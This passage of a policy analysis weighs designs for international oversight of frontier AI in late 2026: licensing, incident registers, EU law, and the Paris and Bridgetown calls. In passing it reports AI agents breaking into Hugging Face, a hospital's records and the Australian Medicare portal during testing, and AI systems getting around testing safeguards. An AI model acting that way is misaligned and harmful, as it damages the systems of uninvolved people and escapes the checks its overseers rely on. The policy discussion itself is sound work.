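Bengio would stop a model until its developer had shown it to be safe, whereas now a model can go ahead unless testers find a serious enough danger. He also says that the companies have no convincing technical solution to the risks, so his requirement, applied strictly, would halt frontier training for now. Supporters of a pause may see that as the purpose, but governments that want the technology are unlikely to accept it.

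Bengio does not say in his speech which body would issue the licences. If national regulators did, Kenya would again depend on an American regulator. Insurance could help the hospital more directly, because someone would have the money to compensate it. An insurer would also have its own reason to inspect the developer, if it could estimate the risk.

In October Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries made a narrower proposal, for an international body that would set containment standards for models capable of hacking and keep a register of serious incidents. Developers would initially have to keep such models physically disconnected from outside networks. The scientists called some of the recent incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. They therefore partly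 agree with LeCun about what went wrong.

An agent disconnected from the internet could not reach Nairobi. The rule would also have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions by Anthropic's models, but it is harder to apply to tasks that need the internet, as in the Australian Medicare case. The register would matter more for those tasks. If it came with a short reporting deadline and a duty to pass on warnings, the hospital could hear of a break-in within days of the developer discovering it.

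Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia suggested in November that developers confidentially notify a regulator before releasing a model with serious hacking ability, and that they limit access where they can foresee that someone is exposed. This could give hospitals time to fix their software, but again only if the regulator warned people abroad.

### European law as the rival answer

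The EU instead uses binding law to regulate companies that want to sell in its market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict the model in the EU or have it withdrawn.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

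These powers already exist and do not depend on a treaty with the United States. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA. Her case is reasonable for models on the European market.

European law cannot directly stop development abroad. It applies to models that companies put on the EU market and generally does not cover research and testing before that point. A developer that expects to sell in Europe has to consider European rules while it builds a model, but it can decide not to sell there.

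Suppose the company with €20 billion in turnover earns €4 billion of it in Europe. It would probably accept expensive tests to keep that business. If complying meant giving up a model that could earn €10 billion elsewhere, it would have good reason to leave the European market. European governments that worry about losing American models would then have to decide whether the rule was worth that loss.

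The law also does little for countries outside the EU. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, Kenyans benefit from changes it makes for Europeans. But Chatham House finds that few other governments have followed Europe's AI rules so far, and Kenya's market is too small for a similar threat to have much effect.

In the Nairobi case, the Commission might receive a report if the model was already on sale in Europe and the incident was serious enough, but it would have no clear duty to tell Kenya. It could not stop an internal test in California, though it could later keep the model off the European market.

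### Which doubts each design addresses

A foreign government may doubt an American developer's competence, its candour, whether it will keep its promises, or its independence from Washington.

| Design | Competence | Candour | Promises | Independence from Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style inspectorate | Helps if inspectors can test models | Checks what governments and companies declare | Can expose violations, but a US veto could block penalties | Little, since the US must admit inspectors |
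| Certification of countries | National regulators test, and others check the regulators | Depends on the home regulator | Turns promises into licence conditions | Little, unless the threat of trade measures works |
| Joint laboratory | Replaces doubts about companies with doubts about the laboratory | Worse for outsiders because of secrecy | Removes the need to rely on companies | Strong if no single state controls it |
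| Scientific panel | General evidence, seldom about one model | Little | None | Some, if many countries choose the experts |
| Network of institutes | Good where testers get enough access | Some | Little | Weak, because Washington can discourage access |
| Licences and an incident register | Good if the experts are independent | Good on incidents that companies find and report | Replaces some promises with duties | Depends on who issues the licences |
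| EU law | Good for models sold in Europe | Can demand documents and access | Fines and market restrictions | The EU decides for its own market but cannot stop a US cut-off |

The joint laboratory is the only design that would clearly take control of the best models away from Washington. It is also among the least likely to be adopted, because the United States would have to give up the most. The incident register would require much less and would address a failure that has already happened, so it is probably the best place to start.

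### When the host country refuses

Any design that requires access to a laboratory needs the consent of the country where the laboratory is located. McBride and Thierer argue that the United States should refuse binding limits, because authoritarian rivals would cheat and catch up. Inspections would reduce that danger. A duty to report incidents would create little of it, because reporting would not slow American companies much.

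Other countries could try to make it worthwhile for the United States to accept oversight. Ho and colleagues suggest offering members access to advanced AI or computing power, but the United States already has more of both than anyone else. Threatening American developers with the loss of foreign customers is more promising, provided enough large markets act together. A group of countries could also begin without the United States by sharing tests of open-weight models and warning one another about incidents, but they would still learn little about what happens inside American laboratories.

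Countries overcame similar objections and agreed on inspections for chemical weapons after difficult talks, but they failed to agree on inspections for biological weapons.

### Capture and delay

Companies can lobby an international body much as they lobby a national one. According to Chatham House, the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. Governments can also misuse such a body. Trager and colleagues warn that some might use its inspections to learn the secrets of companies in rival countries.

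They suggest reserving seats on the board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would make the United States and China more willing to take part, but it would also give the most influence to the governments that others distrust. A body without such seats would be more independent but less likely to gain access to AI laboratories.

International bodies are often slow, too. Standards can take years to negotiate, and Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that year-old frontier models were already outdated. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how including every country gives the UN's talks legitimacy but makes agreement harder. Trager and colleagues would start with a small group if necessary and let others join later. That would be faster, but countries such as Kenya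 might again receive rules they had no part in writing.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House thinks durable rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. The history of nuclear power gives some support to this view. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly if an accident could spread dangerous radiation to them.

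Plans made before a crisis can still matter, because governments in a hurry are likely to use one that already exists. In November 2026 Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A convention on AI incidents, modelled on the 1986 convention, would be a modest part of such a framework.

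Such a convention would oblige the United States to warn Kenya about the agent in the hospital's records. But while other countries can detect radiation themselves, an AI agent may leave no trace that its victim notices. The convention would therefore need a domestic law requiring developers to monitor their tests and report promptly.

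## September to December 2026: negotiations over international oversight

On 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Over the next nine weeks, governments produced two more texts, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown Call to Action. None of the three is legally binding. Their value to a government that distrusts American developers depends mostly on whether they would let that government check anything it can't check now.

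### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The signatories give two grounds for their call. AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, and leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace the ability to manage the risks. The signatories want action from three groups:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
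- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The official list has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the number of countries as 21, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. More than half of the countries are European. The others include Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

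The United States, China, France, Japan and India are not on the list. Britain was also missing at the launch, even though its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised in his General Assembly speech that week that Britain would lead work towards a global agreement on AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

Only a government can make a test mandatory, and the signatories' first demand doesn't say which government should. If each developer's home government did it, the rest of the world would depend on Washington again. The demand also doesn't fit the signatories' stated reasons well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal during the company's own testing, so a rule requiring tests before release would have applied too late. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's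 AI Security Institute, raises the same problem, warning that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model.

Shared incident reports would have helped Australia more, but the call sets no deadline for them. The signatories gained no new access to any model or record. They did show that 20 governments with quite different interests were willing to publicly ask for verification.

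### The American case against global governance

The United States had been refusing such texts for a year and a half. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed a declaration for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign it. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance", as quoted in Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off".

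In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI (Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*). In September 2026 President Trump promised the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". The same week, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

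Vance's argument about innovation is strongest against binding rules. Most frontier developers are American, so strict global rules would burden American companies most. The argument is a weaker reason to refuse the 2025 declaration, which Olson calls "hardly excessive". But a government that opposes binding rules can sensibly refuse vague statements too, since diplomats often build later agreements on earlier ones. Kratsios's fear of "drift" is therefore reasonable. The Paris Call of November 2026, for example, cites the Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting and the Finnish-Norwegian call as its groundwork.

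Trump gave another reason after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The Irish Times quoted him as saying, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." A country that is ahead has little to gain from showing its technology to a rival and might lose its lead by accepting a limit on training. Being ahead is a weaker reason to refuse to share incident reports, which reveal much less. The administration evidently sees the difference, because it agreed with China on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

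Sovereignty is the hardest objection to answer. Americans can vote out officials who regulate AI badly, but they could not vote out the staff of an international agency, which rival governments would help run. But Australians and Kenyans have the same complaint about Washington, whose decisions affect them and whose officials they can't remove. The principle that each country should govern itself doesn't settle who should act when a test in one country damages a computer in another.

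### Replies at the UN

Leaders and diplomats mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In another UN count, given in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI.

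Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, answered the American position most directly. He wanted the UN to consider treating AI as it had treated climate change, possibly through a "UN framework convention on AI safeguards". Under such a convention, governments first agree on general aims and a way of negotiating, then add specific duties later. The United States joined the UN climate convention of 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which added binding targets five years later. A country can therefore join the framework and refuse the duties, but Kratsios could also cite Kyoto as an example of drift.

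On 23 September France, as president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Australian prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach in New York the same day.

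China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also criticised "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides, a reference to the American-led Pax Silica. China had not signed the Finnish-Norwegian call but, unlike the United States, accepts oversight within the UN in principle. China risks little by taking this position, because a consensus rule would let it block any inspection it disliked. China and the United States can also each veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council could not impose inspections on either of them.

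### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

Two UN institutions already deal with AI as a whole. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. Both followed from a report by an advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set up. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel presented its preliminary report there (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*).

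Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion of AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Including these countries is the Dialogue's main advantage over the G7 or a meeting of AI companies. A Kenyan or Barbadian minister can question American officials at the Dialogue, but the officials don't have to produce any documents.

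The panel is more useful for checking claims. It published an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face when the General Assembly opened in September. A government that distrusts both OpenAI and the White House might reasonably give such an account more weight than theirs. However, the panel's job is to analyse existing research. It could describe the Hugging Face attack because others had investigated it and published their findings, but it had no way of discovering the Medicare breach in OpenAI's records.

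### The Paris Call

President Macron's meeting on 9 November brought together about 50 participants, many of them by video, and continued the discussions that G7 leaders had held with AI executives in Evian. The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. So did Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary.

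France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone did not sign at first, and neither the United States nor China did. Ten companies also signed, including Hugging Face and the company whose agents had attacked it in July. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the ten as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

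The table sets out the three groups of commitments and what they would add for a government without its own access to a model.

| Subject | What the signatories promise | What a foreign government could newly check | What it still could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common way to evaluate models for misuse (cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) and loss of control, with non-sensitive results in a public repository | How different models performed, in a standard format | Whether a company had withheld a bad result as "sensitive" |
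| Incident alerts | Better early warning and reporting, a study of a special international mechanism, and confidential government channels for whistleblowers | Some incidents that developers or their employees would otherwise have kept private | Whether a developer had reported everything, or reported it in time |
| Responsibility | Developers disclose known risks, admit qualified independent experts and build in ways to shut models down, while governments clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders | What outside experts found | Whether the experts were free to look where they wanted, and whether the shutdown mechanism works |

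The repository is the most promising part. A standard format would make models easier to compare than they are in the developers' own safety reports. This would help a health ministry in Oslo choosing between two models without a laboratory of its own. The evaluators could also build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which already connects national AI institutes.

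The promise on incidents is much looser. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observes that the Élysée's announcement gives no timetable for implementation and no penalties. OpenAI could therefore again wait about a month to report a breach, as it did in the Medicare case, without clearly breaking the Paris Call. It is also unclear whether the promise of an early warning would have covered Australia, which was not among the first signatories.

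Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* adds that the declaration gives no international authority the power to order a shutdown, and doesn't explain how anyone would stop a system running on many servers at once. The declaration also leaves open how far companies may cite trade secrets to keep evaluators out. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked a means of enforcement. The text includes no shared limits on risk, so each developer can still decide how much risk to accept.

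Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content. He told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that such promises fail without regulators to follow them up, and that anyone who doubted this could "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". But before the shooting there, OpenAI had made Canada no specific promise about warning the police, so the case is better evidence of a missing rule than of a broken promise.

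The Paris Call has stronger terms than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in risk assessment. But its first signatories did not include Google, Meta, xAI or China's Zhipu, all of which had signed in Seoul.

### Companies that sign without their government

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted commitments that their own government did not endorse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had already shown that a developer can disagree with Washington, but the signatures give foreign officials only weak further evidence of independence. Bessent was in the meeting, so the administration presumably knew what the companies were about to sign, and there is no sign that it tried to stop them.

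An objection from Washington would be a better test. If the US government asked American developers to keep new models from French or Norwegian evaluators, as it reportedly did with Britain's AISI in the autumn, a signatory would have to choose between its own government's wishes and a promise it could break without penalty. The signatory would probably deny the evaluators access.

Signing probably required little new of OpenAI and Anthropic, since both had already promised in September to admit outside evaluators. That makes them more likely to comply, but it also means the Paris Call changed their plans less than the headlines suggested.

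The signatures could still help legislators. A Canadian or Dutch committee can now quote OpenAI's promises back to it, as British parliamentarians did with Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The committee could ask, for example, which independent experts tested OpenAI's latest model and which results the company left out of the repository. The committee would have no such promises to quote to Google or Meta.

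### Bridgetown

Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, with more than 250 participants. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, the organisers wanted common principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own systems. They did not try to negotiate a treaty.

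At the close, Guterres asked UN members to produce within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. In his opening speech, reported by WAM (2026), he had rejected a single model for all countries. He wanted countries to use the same terms, make their assessments comparable and learn from one another's serious incidents. Washington could then keep its own system, so it may find the idea easier to tolerate. But Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from either Washington or Beijing.

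The summit paid more attention than the Paris meeting to what poorer countries would do with a warning. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six. Services Australia took five days to confirm the weakness OpenAI had reported. A ministry without such a team might be unable to tell whether the same email was true.

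Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN panel, said models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A government can investigate this without Washington's consent by testing a released model as an ordinary customer or downloading an open-weight one. Of the ideas discussed in Bridgetown, local testing would therefore be the quickest way for distrustful governments to check something for themselves. They would still need people and computers. Participants proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

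Money is the obvious problem. The closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, calls for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capabilities, but contains no firm pledges. Guterres has proposed a global fund starting with about $3 billion, but the text names no donors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was sometimes moving "faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread more quickly in the global South. Both claims may be true, but Microsoft would also gain customers from a faster spread.

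Mottley demanded that AI companies pay if their agents hack a bank in Barbados, and that every sale include a way for the buyer to switch the system off. Europeans had spent the summer worrying that Washington could switch off their models, while Mottley wanted that power for buyers. An off switch would help if a system her government had bought misbehaved, but not if an agent came from a company with which Barbados has no contract. The liability rule would therefore matter more in a case like the Medicare breach. The Paris signatories' promise to clarify liability across borders could help, but a Barbadian bank would first have to learn whose agent had attacked it.

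### What middle powers can bargain with

In a video message to Bridgetown, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris Call. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access, dpa-AFX reported. His proposal is the most concrete answer so far to what countries without frontier developers can offer or threaten.

The condition Macron stated would be easy to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted the principles, and Google could sign them without changing how it tests its models. Market access would give governments real leverage if they made it depend on specific actions, such as getting an independent evaluation before release or reporting incidents within 72 hours.

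Macron also can't impose such a condition on his own, because the EU sets most of the rules for its single market. Yet Al Bayan reports that the list of participants at his Paris meeting included no official EU representative. Because the EU already has the AI Act, the proposal would make the most difference outside the EU, if countries such as Canada, Norway and Japan demanded the same tests. A developer might accept one shared evaluation for all these markets more readily than a separate one for each.

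American cloud and software companies would hate to lose their European revenue, but their customers there could not replace the services quickly, so a threat to exclude all of these companies would not be credible. A threat to keep one new model off the market until its developer submits it for testing is more credible, because customers can keep using the previous model.

The US government could retaliate against a testing rule that mainly affected American companies, as it did against Canada's digital services tax. A larger group of countries would be harder to punish, but the governments agree on few details. Only five countries signed both the September call and the first version of the Paris Call. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange between countries on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

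Britain has tried to bargain with expertise instead. AISI's tests are valuable to the developers and to the American government, which may be one reason Washington restored the institute's access. But an institute that needs goodwill can't easily demand anything, and AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has said the government will consider a law on reporting serious incidents, which would not depend on goodwill.

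Countries could also build advanced AI that Washington does not control. In November 2025 Yoshua Bengio and researchers at several European institutions proposed that countries pool computers, data and talent to develop it together, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). A successful joint model would reduce the harm from an American cut-off and make their threats to exclude American products more believable. However, it would take years to build and would not give them any information about what happens inside OpenAI.

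Middle powers can therefore get more oversight without the US government than its refusals suggest, but mainly after a model's release. They can test what they buy, require reports from companies that want to sell in their markets, and make those companies pay for damage. Their access to unreleased models and internal test records still depends on companies that the US government can overrule.

### The next meetings

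The General Assembly meets on 15 December, two weeks before Guterres leaves office. He said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to the control of AI, but the next secretary-general will decide how hard to push for a framework that member states have not yet agreed to negotiate. The Global Dialogue meets again in May 2027, about halfway through the year he gave member states.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to put AI at the top of the agenda. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Japan and the EU, so it brings together the main AI powers that stayed out of the September call. It works by consensus and can't bind its members. Burnham says he wants principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. This is less ambitious than the institution that Finland and Norway want governments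 to explore.

Governments may be able to agree on incident reporting, partly because national laws could give companies a reason to support an agreement. The EU code of practice already sets reporting deadlines, Australia is considering mandatory reports, and Britain may follow. A developer could soon face several definitions of a serious incident and several deadlines for reporting one. G20 members could agree on one definition, one form and a contact in each government. Warnings would then go to that contact instead of a public inbox, where Services Australia found its warning. Washington could accept this without opening a laboratory to foreign inspectors.
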